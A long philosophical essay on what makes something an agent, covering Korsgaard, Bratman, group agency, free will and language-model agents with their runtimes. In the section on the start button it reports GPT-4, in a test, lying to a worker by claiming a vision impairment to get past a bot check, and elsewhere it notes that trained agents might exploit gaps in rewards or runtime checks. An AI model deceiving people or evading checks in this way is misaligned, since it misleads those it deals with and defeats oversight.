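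*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett 2011), a review of Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution*, explains the idea with a political example. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology, he speaks only for himself. If the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister the job of speaking for the country. The minister doesn't have to be more powerful than the pundit. Similarly, Korsgaard thinks reason speaks for a person because of its role, not because it overpowers the person's desires.

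Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that a collection of desires and habits needs a constitution for a practical reason, since each of us has only one body to act with. Her example is people in whom surgeons have cut the nerves joining the two halves of the brain. In some experiments, each half seems unaware of what the other is doing. If the halves disagreed and each tried to move the limbs in its own way, neither would get anything done, so they would have to come to an agreement. Outside the laboratory, such people get along normally because the halves find other ways to communicate. If the left half turns the neck to look at something, the right half feels the tug and looks too.

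Her other reason is that nobody can deliberate by waiting to see which desire they act on. Even if people always act on their strongest desire, someone making up their mind has to treat some considerations as reasons, so they need a way of choosing that they regard as their own.

Korsgaard extends this to unity over time. Careers and friendships take years, and a person can have them only by treating her later self as the one who will carry on. "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead", she writes, reversing the usual order of explanation. She compares a person to a state. People who share a territory and a history are a nation, but they become a state only by adopting a way to settle conflicts and make decisions. The state doesn't have to be some further thing underneath the citizens. She accepts that on this view there are "agents of different sizes", since a company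 can also organise itself to act as a unit.

If Korsgaard is right, a sceptic who wants to distinguish a computer from a person has to show that nothing organises the computer's parts. Finding only parts and no single self inside the computer isn't enough, because the same is true of a person.

### Whether a disorganised agent is still an agent

Korsgaard also makes the stronger claim that someone who acted on each impulse as it came, with no general principle for choosing among them, would not be acting at all. There would be only "a mere heap" of impulses. Her reason is that a person can step back from any desire and see it as just another force inside her. Garnett doubts the claim, because a person can step back from a principle in the same way and ask why she should follow it. In practice, people stop reflecting when they have to act, and they act on whatever principle or desire they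 haven't yet questioned.

Korsgaard's main example of disunity is a student called Jeremy. He sits down to study for an exam but feels restless, so he goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window and goes in to look at it. Before he finds it, he meets his friend Neil, who takes him to a bar. The noise gives Jeremy a headache, so he goes home without having a beer and is in too much pain to study.

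Jeremy's evening was clearly frustrating, but it's less clear in what sense he was disunified. Garnett points out that all evening Jeremy followed the single principle of doing what he most wanted at the time. A well-organised person could have had the same evening. Suppose Jeremy was in love with Neil, and the book was a rare edition he had long wanted to give his father. Each change of plan would then have been sensible, but he still would have got nothing done.

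Garnett suggests that there may simply be unified and disunified agents, just as there are agile and clumsy ones. This seems right, since we would blame Jeremy for failing the exam, and we could hardly blame him if he hadn't been doing anything. Division isn't always a fault, either. Republican constitutions are designed to separate powers, and an AI system in which one model writes code and another looks for errors may well be more reliable than either model alone.

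This suggests that a system needs much less unity to be an agent than to be an effective one, though it doesn't undermine Korsgaard's basic distinction between what a part does and what the whole does.

### Frankfurt on caring and Bratman on plans

Garnett also uses an example from Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption, but she can't bring herself to sign the papers. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, and she isn't following a principle that other mothers should follow too. On Korsgaard's view it's hard to see how not signing could be her action, even though few things she ever does will be more her own.

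Frankfurt's explanation is that she cares about the child. He distinguished caring from wanting because a person can want something for only a moment, whereas caring includes a commitment to go on caring. A man who stops wanting an ice cream when it starts to rain has lost nothing, but if he cares about his marriage and notices that he is losing interest in it, he will probably try to do something about that. For Frankfurt, commitments like this organise a person's will, partly by making some actions impossible for her to go through with.

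Frankfurt agrees with Korsgaard that an agent is a whole with some lasting order, but disagrees about what provides the order. His account of the mother seems better. His view also allows for a person whose commitments are terrible, whereas Korsgaard hopes to show that a fully unified person would have to be moral.

Michael Bratman's account is less dramatic and probably the easiest to apply to machines. He noticed that intentions do a job that desires don't. Suppose that on Monday Ana decides to take the Thursday morning train to Leeds to see her sister. From then on:

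- She doesn't reopen the question every few hours.
- She looks for a ticket, because the plan requires one.
- She turns down a dentist's appointment on Thursday morning, because it conflicts with the plan.
- She leaves the details, such as where to have lunch, until later.

Her sister and her own later self can now rely on her. Ana should reconsider the plan if her sister falls ill, but not merely because staying at home looks slightly more attractive on Wednesday night. Bratman thought that plans like this, and broader policies about how to treat one's own desires, are much of what unifies a person's conduct over time.

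In *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, Korsgaard (2014) distinguishes two conceptions of agency. On the naturalistic conception, a person is an agent when certain of her mental states cause her movements. On the normative conception, which Korsgaard prefers, a person makes herself an agent by following certain principles. Bratman's plans fit the naturalistic conception fairly well, since we can describe them by their function. In the 1980s, computer scientists used his theory to design programs with separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions.

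Many AI agents now write themselves a list of steps and return to it as they work. Whether the list is a plan in Bratman's sense depends on how it affects the agent's later decisions. If a coding agent has decided to fix a fault without changing the database, an experimenter could tell it halfway through the work that changing the database would be slightly quicker. In another run, the experimenter could tell it that the fault is in the database. If the list is a plan, the agent should keep to it after the first message but drop it after the second. If the agent drops it in both cases, the list is only a record of what the agent was going to do. If the agent keeps to it in both, it is ignoring evidence that the plan cannot work.

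The noughts-and-crosses program that searches ahead has no plans of this kind. It works out its move afresh on each turn. Committing to later moves in advance would not help it, because it will score the positions in exactly the same way on later turns. Plans are useful to agents whose attention wanders, whose desires change or who have little time to think.

### Three judges

It's easier to see how the parts combine in a committee than in a person. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, and that such a group can't form its views simply by taking a majority vote on each question.

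Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority is not, because it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. If the court simply reported these votes, lawyers for both sides could quote it in their favour.

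One remedy is for the judges to vote only on the two premises and apply the law to the results. The court then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. Another remedy is to vote only on the conclusion. The court then finds him not liable but has no agreed reason to give, because B and C reject different premises.

With the first procedure, nobody can work out the court's view on liability by counting the judges' views on liability. In another court, A might again answer yes to every question, while B thinks there was no contract and no breach, and C thinks the defendant did what he was accused of but that there was no contract. One judge would again find him liable and two would not, but this court finds him not liable because most of its judges think there was no contract. The two courts have the same tally on liability and reach opposite verdicts. The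 verdict still depends entirely on what the judges think, but it depends on their views about all the questions together, not just about liability.

This isn't a peculiarity of courts or of this voting rule. List and Pettit proved that where questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent views from the members
- give every member the same weight
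- decide each question by the members' views on that question alone, using the same rule for every question
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers

A group that votes on the premises gives up the third. List and Pettit also describe a less mechanical procedure, which looks much more like a person making up her mind. The group takes provisional votes, notices when they conflict with something it has already decided, and discusses which view to give up.

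A court that uses such a procedure has something Korsgaard would recognise as a constitution. A pocket calculator could apply the law to the two premises, so at least some of the unity that matters can come from a procedure, and the sceptic can't assume that a mechanism lacks it. But the sceptic can fairly reply that the judges already had minds before they voted. Three thermostats that voted on whether to turn on the heating would also reach a consistent decision, but that alone wouldn't show that they, or the group, wanted anything.

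### Agents with no sense of self

A court depends on its members knowing who they are. Judge B, for example, has to know that B's vote is hers. One might think that every group agent depends in this way on members with selves, and that a single agent needs one self to unite it. Baker thought an agent needed a first-person perspective, and many other philosophers agree that rational agents need the concept "I".

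Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (2017) that "we" could serve the same function. Roelofs imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, who are so closely connected that they think only in terms of the pair and never think "I". They regard their two bodies roughly as other people regard their two arms.

One objection to the idea that Alfie and Bettie could act intentionally is that an agent must know that it is the one acting. Someone who says "I didn't know I was doing that" usually has a good excuse, which suggests that this knowledge is required. Roelofs answers that dogs do things for reasons without thinking of themselves as the ones doing them. Intentional action may depend instead on the system representing the action in a way that connects it with its reasons.

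We also use "I" to get from knowledge to action, as Baker's story of the amnesiac millionaire showed. But if Alfie's brain and Bettie's could each move either body, the thought "we have left a pan on the stove" would be enough for them to act, and whichever body was closer could turn off the gas.

Carol Rovane objects that Alfie and Bettie would no longer be two agents. She thinks we should count agents by their rational points of view, the sets of considerations they are committed to reconciling, and Alfie and Bettie would largely share one. Roelofs replies that the pair and its members could all be agents at the same time. If so, people might themselves be groups of smaller agents without knowing it. Roelofs says this shows only what is possible, and that whether people are in fact like this depends on further questions about consciousness and the brain.

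This possibility is awkward for anyone who wants cohesion to pick out exactly one agent in each case. It also means that a machine's lack of a single "I" wouldn't settle much about its agency. Roelofs mentions artificial intelligences as a case where the boundaries between agents could be more fluid than among people.

### Agents as bargains

Korsgaard's ideal agent settles its conflicts on principle. In 2025, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed a less tidy picture that he calls coalitional agency. In this picture, an agent consists of parts with their own beliefs and goals, and its actions result from a bargain among them.

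If one partner in a couple likes mountains and the other likes the sea, they might agree to take turns choosing the holiday. An observer who assumed the couple had a single favourite kind of holiday would predict wrongly half the time, while one who knew about the agreement would be right every year. So the couple as a whole reliably alternates between mountains and sea, though neither partner wants to alternate for its own sake.

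A bargain also depends on what the parts say they want, and they may not be honest. In the judges' case, if they vote on the premises, the court will find the defendant liable, which Judge B thinks is wrong. B could prevent this by pretending to believe that there was no contract. Most of the judges would then deny that there was a contract, and the court would reach the verdict B prefers. Ngo therefore considers it important to find procedures under which the parts do best by being truthful.

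The coalitional picture fits a lot of human behaviour, such as promising oneself a treat for finishing a task. But it leaves open what the parts are, and without independent evidence of that, we could explain any inconsistency by adding another part. The picture is more useful for things like companies or groups of AI agents, where we can identify the parts before we see what they do.

If an agent is a bargain among its parts, its ends can change even when the parts' preferences stay the same. For example, the couple might go to the sea every year if one of them started paying for everything.

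### Agents in pieces

Owen Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors question an assumption that all these views share, that the things an agent needs will usually come together. They list four: goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to make plans, and the ability to carry them out. In a person these are mixed together, but they can also come from separate systems connected by scaffolding.

We already have many arrangements like this. A patient in a coma supplies the goals, and a doctor supplies everything else. A client tells a web designer what kind of site she wants, and the designer works out how to build it without knowing why she wants it. A company has a legal purpose but no mind, so its board makes the plans. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors expect AI will let us separate the pieces more completely, and they think it is a mistake to assume AI agents will be unitary like humans.

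If they are right, a system might supply excellent plans and have no goals of its own. People can, to some extent, plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would break into her house without wanting to do it. Navigation software plans routes without caring whether anybody arrives. But Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors worry that building a very capable planner could produce goals by accident, which would then distort its plans, as a commission may distort a financial adviser's advice.

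This is a good reason not to look for an agent inside every clever component, but it doesn't refute the view that an agent is a whole that holds together, because parts can be separate without being in conflict. The doctor and the patient are two people, but if the doctor faithfully does what the patient would have wanted, one set of ends governs the treatment. Being a single person doesn't guarantee this kind of unity, since hardly anything governs Jeremy's evening.

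### The Cartesian cut

Most language-model agents are divided in roughly this way. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as having two main parts, a learned core (the language model) and a runtime (the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop). The runtime carries out the core's commands, but it also assembles the prompt, stores the memory, and controls when to retry and when to stop. The paper calls the boundary between the two parts the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division between mind and body, though it makes no claim about whether the core has a mind.

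Brains have no such boundary. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep a person upright and breathing. Other circuits choose among competing actions, and the cortex influences all of them by predicting what might happen. Evolution added the newer circuits to the old ones without replacing them, and they exchange signals constantly. Brains predict because prediction helps them control the body, whereas language models learned to predict first and engineers then found a way to use the predictions for control.

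In a language-model agent, the core and the runtime can pass information to each other only through a narrow channel of text and commands. If the core is uncertain about something, for instance, the runtime can take account of this only if the uncertainty shows up in the text. This helps explain why agents are so sensitive to the format of a prompt. Badly designed tools can also make a model seem less capable than it is, and a small repair to the runtime can then make the whole system much more capable.

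The division also has advantages. Commands pass through the channel as text, so engineers can record them, block some of them or run them in a sealed-off environment. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes designs on either side of the usual one. "Bounded services" only give advice or check work, and leave people to act. "Integrated agents" learn to do most of what the runtime now does, which may make them more robust but gives engineers fewer places to step in.

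The narrow channel doesn't seem enough to show that the cut prevents a language-model agent from being a whole. The halves of a split brain can coordinate through a tug on the neck, which is a much narrower channel than a page of text. The narrow channel may well make the agent clumsier without stopping it from being an agent.

The more serious question is whether the core and the runtime work towards the same end. Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the runtime stores notes, retrieves the relevant ones and reruns the tests after each change. All of this serves the repair. But suppose the runtime also blocks access to the customer database. That rule doesn't serve the repair and might even hinder it, so it looks more like an outside barrier than part of the agent. Korsgaard might count it as part of the agent if the core treated the rule as a reason to stay out and stopped looking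 for other ways in, but not if the core stopped only because it couldn't get in.

The cut is also becoming weaker. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports that developers increasingly reward models in training for the results of long sequences of tool calls. A model trained this way may learn for itself when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from errors, even if the runtime still relays its commands. Such an agent would probably hold together better, but it might also learn to exploit gaps in the reward or in the runtime's checks.

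### Which unit is the agent

Someone who says that "the AI" deleted a file could mean the model, the trained network that many users share. They could also mean a running instance, the network processing the text of one session, or the whole assembly of instances, runtime, notes and tools.

The model is the least convincing of these candidates. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each use an agent built on the same model to negotiate the rent. If the model were the agent, it would be trying to raise and lower the rent at once, and nothing in the network would settle the conflict. The model may have tendencies that show up on both sides, such as refusing to lie about damp in the property. These tendencies are worth knowing about, but they are more like traits that siblings get from their upbringing than a single will.

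A running instance fits this view better. The landlord's instance has one task and can weigh a higher rent against the risk of an empty flat. But it may not last. When the text of a session gets too long, the runtime may summarise it and start a new session from the summary. If the instance is the agent, the agent that opened the negotiation in the morning may no longer exist by the afternoon.

Korsgaard discusses a similar case from Thomas Nagel. In an imaginary society, each person over thirty is copied into new matter every year, and so never ages. She thinks such a "series-person" would be one person, because it could carry out projects and have lasting relationships. By the same reasoning, a series of instances that carries out one plan is one agent. It is unified by whatever carries the plan from each instance to the next, which in present systems is mostly the notes and the runtime.

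This favours the assembly, but an assembly has no fixed boundaries. If two of its ten instances keep undoing each other's changes to the same file, no cohesive agent includes both unless something makes them agree. Experiments can show how often instances conflict in this way. An assembly may also include a person. If the landlord reads every message and decides whether to send it, perhaps the agent is the landlord together with her software, and the software is only a part of it. We could also avoid choosing between the assembly and its instances by following Roelofs and saying that the assembly and some of its instances are all agents.

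We do have to choose where to intervene. Closing one session may not stop the negotiation, because the runtime can start another from the notes. Retraining the model would change how every assembly that uses it behaves, but the landlord's agent would still be trying to get a good rent. If the company that makes the agent replaces the model, the notes, task and tools stay, so by Korsgaard's standard it is still the same agent, though it may decide differently about mentioning the damp.

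## Whether a system governed by laws can choose

Whether the landlord's agent mentions the damp depends on its software, its notes and the messages it receives. A sceptic may say that it therefore decides nothing, because it couldn't have done anything else. This objection relies on premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that every step a computer takes follows from physical law and its program. Wyard, in *Digital Computers will Always be Machines*, says that because digital computers are fully deterministic, we can always trace what one does to something outside it, such as its programmer or a stimulus from its environment.

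The obvious reply is that people obey physical laws too, and that we can trace their behaviour to outside sources in the same way. *Free Will* (Steward and Law, 2023) describes a man who steals his neighbour's car because of his character and values, which came from his genes and upbringing. He may have fallen in with the wrong friends when he was ten, but he chose them because of what he was like then, which also came from his genes and upbringing. So if following laws rules out deciding, nobody has ever decided anything, and if it doesn't, premise 1 gives no reason to think that computers can't decide.

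This parity reply doesn't show that computers decide, since someone could hold that neither people nor computers do. But few people who say "it's only a program" also think that surgeons never decide to operate. A sceptic who accepts that surgeons decide, but not that computers do, has to deny that laws govern people in the way they govern computers.

### Steward's open future

Determinism is the view that the laws of nature, together with the complete state of the world at one time, allow only one future. A thing can obey laws even if determinism is false, just as chess players obey the rules of chess although the rules rarely leave them only one move. The philosopher Helen Steward thinks animals are in this position. She accepts that the laws of physics apply to her without exception, but thinks they constrain what she does without determining it.

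Steward calls her view Agency Incompatibilism. She holds that to act is to settle something that was not already settled. Brayford (2022), in *In our own image*, a thesis that criticises the view, sets out the main argument of her 2012 book, which has four steps:

1. In a deterministic universe, only one future is possible.
2. If any animal moves itself, more than one future is possible.
3. Some animals do move themselves.
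4. So the universe is not deterministic.

A swallow can't choose to skip the migration, but on Steward's view it settles which route it takes and where it flies in the flock. She excludes the paramecium, a single-celled creature that backs away from obstacles and turns, because it is too simple for us to distinguish the creature from a body it controls.

*Agency as a Two-Way Power* (Steward, 2020) distinguishes one-way powers from two-way powers. Water's power to dissolve copper sulphate is one-way, because under the right conditions the water must dissolve it. A woman in a chair has a two-way power to stand up, because at a given moment she can either use it or not, even if we hold everything before that moment fixed. Steward says we find two-way powers only in the animate world.

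If Steward is right, the parity reply fails, because the woman could have stayed in her chair but the noughts-and-crosses program that searches ahead couldn't have made a different move, although both obey every law of physics. Engineers design chips so that the same state and the same input always give the same next state, whatever the individual electrons do. Steward accepts that the world contains "little oases of predictability", and a computer is one that people built deliberately.

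A determinist will reject step 2, and Steward's defence of it is not very strong. *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* (Steward 2014) bases that defence on our concept of agency. Steward argues, partly from research on child development, that people come to think of an agent as something whose movements aren't the inevitable result of what went before. She admits that this argument isn't conclusive, and that her opponents can use words like "settle" in a sense that doesn't require an open future.

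Even if Steward is right about our concept of agency, the concept may contain a mistake. If physicists proved that the laws allow only one future, we would probably conclude that fetching a stick had never required an open future, and few of us would conclude that no dog had ever fetched one. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, also thinks Steward needs a stronger case that agency and determinism are incompatible.

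Steward does better when she questions determinism itself. Her interviewer, Stephen Law, pointed out that when a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers tend to find another planet pulling on it, so perhaps we should expect laws to account for everything. She answered that planets are unusually orderly. If someone lets go of a $100 bill in St Mark's Square, nobody can accurately predict where it will land, even if they know the speed and direction of the wind. A determinist can reply that we just don't know enough details, but this assumes what the determinist was supposed to prove.

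### Organisms as causes

In his doctoral thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, which Kevin Mitchell supervised, Potter (2025) defends a similar view with more biology. He argues that a whole organism, and not only its molecules, can cause its behaviour. On his account, behaviour depends mainly on what things mean to the organism, and much less on the physical details that carry the meaning. For example, a woman will leave a building whether she hears the fire alarm or a colleague shouts to her, although different nerves fire in each case.

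Potter also argues that modern physics doesn't support the idea that the past fixes our choices. In his model of deliberation, a person can physically take more than one action, and has enough control over which one they take that the choice isn't mere luck.

The argument about meaning seems to apply to some computers as well. The searching program would make the same move on a different chip with different voltages, because its move depends on the position, not the voltages. If this is enough to make a whole organism a cause, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for the program. Potter could reply that the position means nothing to the program, but that reply relies on premise 4, that nothing matters to a computer, not on premise 1. His argument about openness, however, would exclude ordinary computers for the same reason as Steward's.

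### Options in a calculation

Compatibilists think that choosing doesn't require more than one possible future. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Possibility and Could-ness* that someone can choose, and can truly say "I could have chosen differently", even if no other choice was physically possible. He explains this by describing how a planning program works.

Suppose the searching program is playing noughts. The top row has two noughts, the middle row has two crosses, the bottom row has a nought and then a cross, and the right-hand column is empty. It is the program's turn, so it lists its three possible moves and works out where each would lead.

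| Move | What would follow | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | The program completes the top row | +1 |
| Middle right | This blocks the crosses, the opponent takes the top right, and the game is a draw | 0 |
| Bottom right | The opponent completes the middle row | −1 |

The program plays top right. Given its code and the position, no other move was physically possible. But nothing showed that top right was the move until the program had compared all three moves, so it couldn't have skipped the comparison. The two rejected moves were therefore options in the calculation, and the program needed them to reach its answer.

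According to *Possibility and Could-ness*, "I could do it" is short for "I could do it if I wanted". In this sense the program could have played middle right, because it had that move on its list and would have played it if draws had scored highest. It couldn't have played top left, because there was already a nought there. This difference is real even though physics ruled out both moves. Likewise, a man on a cliff could jump if he chose to, even if his brain makes it certain that he won't choose to.

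The program also has to treat its own next move as not yet fixed. If it first predicted its move and then played whatever it had predicted, any prediction would come true, and it would have no reason to prefer one move to another. *Ain't Nobody Here But Us Machines*, a book chapter by a computer scientist, quotes Drew McDermott's definition that a system has free will if and only if it makes decisions using a model of causes in which it marks itself as exempt from causation. Most people mean much more than this by free will, but the definition does explain why our choices feel open to us while we are making them.

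Dennett defended a similar view in *Freedom Evolves* (2003). The philosopher J. L. Austin had described missing a short putt and being annoyed with himself because he could have holed it under precisely the same conditions. Dennett thought that to find out whether a golfer could have holed a putt, we should look at how he does with similar putts instead of asking about the precise conditions. Engineers do much the same when a program misses a winning move. Rerunning it from exactly the same state would only repeat the mistake, so they test it on similar positions to find out whether it can usually find a win.

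One reader objected to Yudkowsky that whether a system governed by laws can choose is a matter of definition, not fact. That is partly true, but the sceptic depends on a definition too. "He couldn't have done otherwise" excuses a man who was locked in a room, because he couldn't leave however much he wanted to. The sceptic applies the same excuse to a program, even though the program had three options and rejected two.

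A harder case is a woman with severe agoraphobia. She would leave the house if she chose to, but her fear prevents her from choosing to. Yudkowsky's test implies that she could leave, which seems wrong. Compatibilists can answer that a person's choices must also respond to reasons, and that hers don't if she would stay home even for her daughter's wedding. By this standard, the searching program responds very well to the position on the board but to nothing else.

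### Random sampling

Someone who thinks determinism stops computers from choosing might hope that the random sampling of a language model's tokens solves the problem.

Suppose a coding agent has to keep or delete a file, and its model gives "keep" a probability of 0.9 and "delete" 0.1. The software draws a random number to pick between them, and the agent deletes the file. The number usually comes from a deterministic formula, so the same starting value would give the same number again. Engineers could replace the formula with a truly random physical process, and the outcome would then not be determined in advance. Brayford says a similar appeal to quantum randomness merely exchanges "an orderly master for a chaotic one", and here too the agent would have no more control over the file than before.

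Steward agrees that randomness isn't enough, although she thinks agency requires an open future. In her 2012 book she said that a piece of radium has two-way powers, because it may or may not emit a particle at a given moment. By 2020 she thought this was a mistake, because nothing about the radium explains why it emits a particle at one moment and not another. Likewise, the agent's training and instructions explain why the probability of deleting the file was 0.1, but nothing about the agent explains why it deleted the file this time. An engineer who wanted fewer deletions would try to lower that probability and would leave the random numbers alone.

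This makes it hard to say what Steward thinks animals have that radium lacks. If a thrush sings at noon, and everything before noon was compatible with its staying silent, then nothing about the thrush before noon explains why it sang. Steward answers that the whole animal influences its own parts as it acts. When an animal tries to dance, for example, its trying coordinates the right neurons, and this coordination is part of the trying, not a later effect of it. That may be a good account of how the neurons come to work together, but they could do so just as well if the past had made the dance inevitable.

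A system that uses randomness may still be able to choose. A poker player, for example, may decide to bluff at random one time in ten because that makes her harder to predict.

### The start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, gives a different reason for denying that programs act. He begins with a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had to get past a check that websites use to keep out bots. With some prompting from the testers, it asked a worker on an online platform to complete the check. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with a vision impairment. Calderonio asks whether this lie was the machine's own action.

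He compares the model to a car factory that runs by itself once someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute out of other parts. In his view the robots were carrying out a program that allowed for adaptation, not making a decision, and nothing would have happened if nobody had pressed the button. He thinks the same would be true of a factory that could make any object, since somebody would still have to start it and say what to make.

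But an AI agent that watches a server can run on a timer for months without a person starting each job. Calderonio would say that it still depends on the person who first started it. Starting the agent is then rather like starting a life. A woman who spent three years as a frozen embryo would never have done anything if a technician hadn't thawed the embryo, and she had no chance to object, but we don't think she has been carrying out the technician's commands ever since. Interactional asymmetry, too, requires only that a system change the conditions of its interaction with its surroundings, so a system can meet this requirement even if something outside started it.

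Calderonio thinks the comparison with people fails because children grow out of their parents' control, whereas an AI system always needs input. But "input" covers both commands and information. A log entry showing that a disk is full gives an agent information without specifying a response. People need information too, since a person who could no longer see, hear or feel anything would have very little to decide.

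He also says that an organism will act even without an outside trigger, while an algorithm will do nothing. This is true of a program that nobody has started, but once started, a program that looks for prime numbers will keep running without further input. It stops if the power fails, just as a brain stops working within minutes without oxygen.

Calderonio's best point is that a person can refuse a prompt and a machine can't. A man who hears his alarm clock can stay in bed, whereas a factory whose start button is pressed can only build the car or fail. Language models do refuse some requests, but Calderonio replies that a refusal the designers planned only carries out their criteria, and that even a random refusal carries out the will of whoever added the randomness. He is right that random refusals don't show a will of the machine's own, for the same reason that random sampling doesn't.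 But a girl whose parents taught her to refuse lifts from strangers is still refusing when she turns one down. If Calderonio discounts a refusal because its causes lie outside the system, he is relying on premise 1 again, and the parity reply applies to him too.

Calderonio mainly wants to keep people responsible for what their machines do. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, he blames the commander who switched it on knowing that it might make mistakes. This seems fair, but it would be just as fair if the weapon were an agent. We would blame a commander who sent out a soldier he knew was reckless, though we would blame the soldier as well.

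## What happens between input and output

The two noughts-and-crosses programs make the same moves, but only one of them compares what would follow from each possible move. If that difference matters to whether a program is an agent, we can't always tell agents from other things by watching what they do. We can credit a friend with intentions without looking inside her head because we already know that she works in roughly the way we do, which we can't assume about a machine.

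### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone types. He described a machine that could do this for an hour:

1. A very large team of programmers lists every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
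2. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
3. The judge answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they don't show that he is any good at chess.

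Block denies that, by this reasoning, the intelligence of every program belongs to its programmers. He argues that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people built it, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents did a lot to produce it. This matters for language models because nobody wrote their replies in advance. A sceptic can still say that the models echo the people who wrote their training text, but how far they do so is an empirical question.

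Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to agency. Suppose the judge proposes a game of noughts and crosses in which three in a row loses. The small table of moves failed when the rule changed, but Block's machine plays well because its list includes conversations in which the judge explains the new rule. The machine would also pass any behavioural test of whether a system responds to the effects of its actions, even though the programmers did all the adapting when they listed a suitable reply to everything the judge could tell it.

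A follower of Dennett could accept that the machine is an agent, since "it wants to win" predicts its moves. But if the machine insulted the judge, the judge would do better to complain to the programmers than to reason with it. Block seems right that how a system produces its behaviour can matter even when the behaviour is the same. He doesn't require a machine to work as people do, and allows that Martians with very different psychological mechanisms could be intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond "richness" in how it processes information.

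### Why no real computer is such a table

Suppose a conversation has 500 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible strings is 10,000 to the power of 500, or 10^2000. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) does the same calculation for 100 words and gets 10^400, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Most of these strings are nonsense, but excluding those still leaves an enormous number. Block considered an estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. Even if the machine stored only one reply to each remark, it would need about 10^750 branches for a conversation in which the judge made 50 remarks.

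Block answered that his machine need only be logically possible. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, since a definition should cover imaginary cases too, but it doesn't help show that an actual computer is only a table. Scott Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the table is finite but needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers is tiny by comparison, so if it converses sensibly for an hour, it must be using something far more compact than Block's table.

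A language model might store a limited set of cases and adapt whichever is closest to its input, without working out the consequences of what it says. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) describes a theory of this kind, on which a model can do only tasks that closely resemble something it was trained on. If the theory is right, models should do worse than people at rare tasks, such as "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) likewise argues that a system relying on a table can respond to an unfamiliar goal only by crude interpolation, whereas one with a model of the world can reason about what to do. So an obvious way to tell these systems apart is to give them many unfamiliar goals.

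### What success at long tasks requires

Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, asks when a system that behaves like an agent must also be structured like one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give something close to a partial answer. They prove that any system that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model.

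In their theorem, an environment has a set of states and a set of actions, and each action has a certain chance of leading from one state to another. A world model is a set of estimates of these chances. Two further terms need defining:

- *Goal depth*, n, is the number of subgoals that the system has to achieve in order. "Go to the kitchen, turn on the dishwasher, return to the charger" has depth 3. If a goal offers alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer, its depth is that of the longest alternative.
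- *Regret*, which they also call the failure rate, δ, limits how far the system falls short of the best possible one. Its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot could repair the machine 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to manage at least 72%.

Let P be the true chance that some action leads to some state, and let P̂ be the estimate of it that we can extract from the system's choices. Then for n greater than 1:

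|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot moves on the icy floor where the mouse looked for cheese, and it ends up on the side it heads for with probability 0.75. The table gives the largest possible error in the estimate of this probability.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
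| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

So even a robot that does rather badly must contain accurate information about the floor if it keeps up that level of success on very long tasks.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the system choices. Suppose the robot has to head right from the middle square 100 times, returning to the middle after each attempt. It succeeds if it presses a red button at the start and then arrives on the right at most 60 times, or if it presses a green button and then arrives more than 60 times. It will probably arrive about 75 times, so a good robot presses green. If the experimenter raises the threshold from 60 to 90, a good robot presses red. By trying every threshold, the experimenter finds that the robot switches from green to red at about 75, and concludes that the chance of arriving on each attempt is about 0.75, without examining the floor or the inside of the robot.

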